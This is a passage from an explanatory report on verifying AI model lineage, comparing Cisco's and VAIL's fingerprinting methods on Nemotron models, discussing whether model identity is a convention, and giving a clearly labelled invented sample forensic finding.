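Cisco's method averages five measurements of a model's weights. It ignores the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because unrelated models often share one. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the example of StableLM and Pythia. VAIL's method runs fixed inputs through a model and builds a linear approximation of how the model turns them into scores for the next token. It uses the sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues as the fingerprint.

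For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. They used the closest 15 of 184 models for Cisco's method and the closest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's.

| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Range | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 7–33% | 28.1% | 0–54% |
| Nvidia | 11.9% | 7–33% | 20.4% | 1–38% |
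| Llama | 0.0% | 0% | 3.9% | 0–18% |
| *Qwen share of whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | | *14.9%* | |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. When the researchers shuffled the Qwen shares among the Nemotron models 100,000 times, none of the shuffles produced as strong an ordering for Cisco's method, and only one did for VAIL's. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had no more Qwen neighbours than expected by chance.

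The difference is clear for groups but often not for single models. With Cisco's method, the number of Qwen neighbours has the same range for models that started from Qwen's weights as for those that started from Nvidia's, so a Nemotron model with five Qwen neighbours out of 15 could belong to either group. With VAIL's method, at least one model made from Qwen had no Qwen model among its 100 nearest neighbours.

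The design may make the methods look weaker than they are. Cisco's catalogue contains 22 Nemotron models made from Qwen, so for each one, the other 21 could fill all 15 places, and none of them counts as a Qwen neighbour. An examiner would learn more from how often the documented parent ranks first. The shuffling test may make the methods look stronger than they are, because it treats the models as independent although several belong to the same series.

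VAIL's method also found more Qwen neighbours than expected for the models built on Nvidia's own weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without sharing any weights. Chang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cause is this training data, differences between the catalogues or methods, or chance.

Cisco's rules treat descent as a fact about a model's history and a fingerprint as a sign of it, so similarity alone never establishes descent. To establish it, the examiner needs official documentation that names the parent model and the method, verification of checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis.

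### Is a model's identity a matter of convention?

Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that a model's identity is a convention rather than a property. Testing can show that two models behave differently but can't prove that they behave the same, because they may still differ on an input nobody has tested. Comparing their internal structure doesn't solve the problem either, because reordering units or rotating representations can give the same function endlessly many internal forms.

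Glukhov asks people who compare models to state what they mean by "the same". For example, a quantised copy may count as the same model if small differences in behaviour don't matter, but as a different one if the weights must be identical.

The argument about testing is strongest when an examiner sees only outputs. An examiner who has both model files can sometimes prove that the models compute the same function without testing any inputs, by showing that their weights match after reordering. The many internal forms are a practical problem for fingerprinting mainly because they help a copy escape detection. They don't make separately trained models more likely to match unit by unit.

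A model descends from another if someone started training it from the other's weights, regardless of what convention we use for calling two models the same. It remains a descendant even if it changes so much that it can't be recognised by any method. Two models could also, in principle, have identical weights without either descending from the other.

Convention determines which kinds of descent matter. Cisco's rules count formal distillation as descent, even though the student may share no weights with its teacher. They don't count training on another model's synthetic data. The Korean project allowed participants to borrow architectural ideas but not trained weights. An examiner should therefore say which event the evidence supports, such as the reuse of weights, and let a court, customer or regulator decide whether that event broke a rule.

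### A sample finding

The models and numbers below are invented, but a finding might read like this:

> The examiners compared Plover-7b, the suspect, with Heron-7b, the source. They ran both models on their own computers, using 200 private texts chosen before they received Plover. The TrFP score was 0.91, above the cut-off of 0.5 that they had set in advance. They ran the same test on 60 separately trained control models, 12 of them with Heron's architecture, and the highest score was 0.38. If the controls are independent and resemble an innocent suspect, this result is consistent with a false-match rate of up to about 5%. On GhostSpec, which compares weights, Plover and Heron scored 0.95 and no control scored above 0.41. The examiners conclude that Plover and Heron probably share trained weights. The scores don't show which model came first. Heron's developer supplied dated checkpoints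 from the start of training, the earliest of which are seven months older than Plover's release. Plover's developer supplied none. Both models may descend from an earlier model that the examiners haven't seen. Separate training on nearly identical data is less likely but remains possible, because no control was trained on Heron's data. The examiners did not investigate who made Plover or whether they had permission to use Heron.
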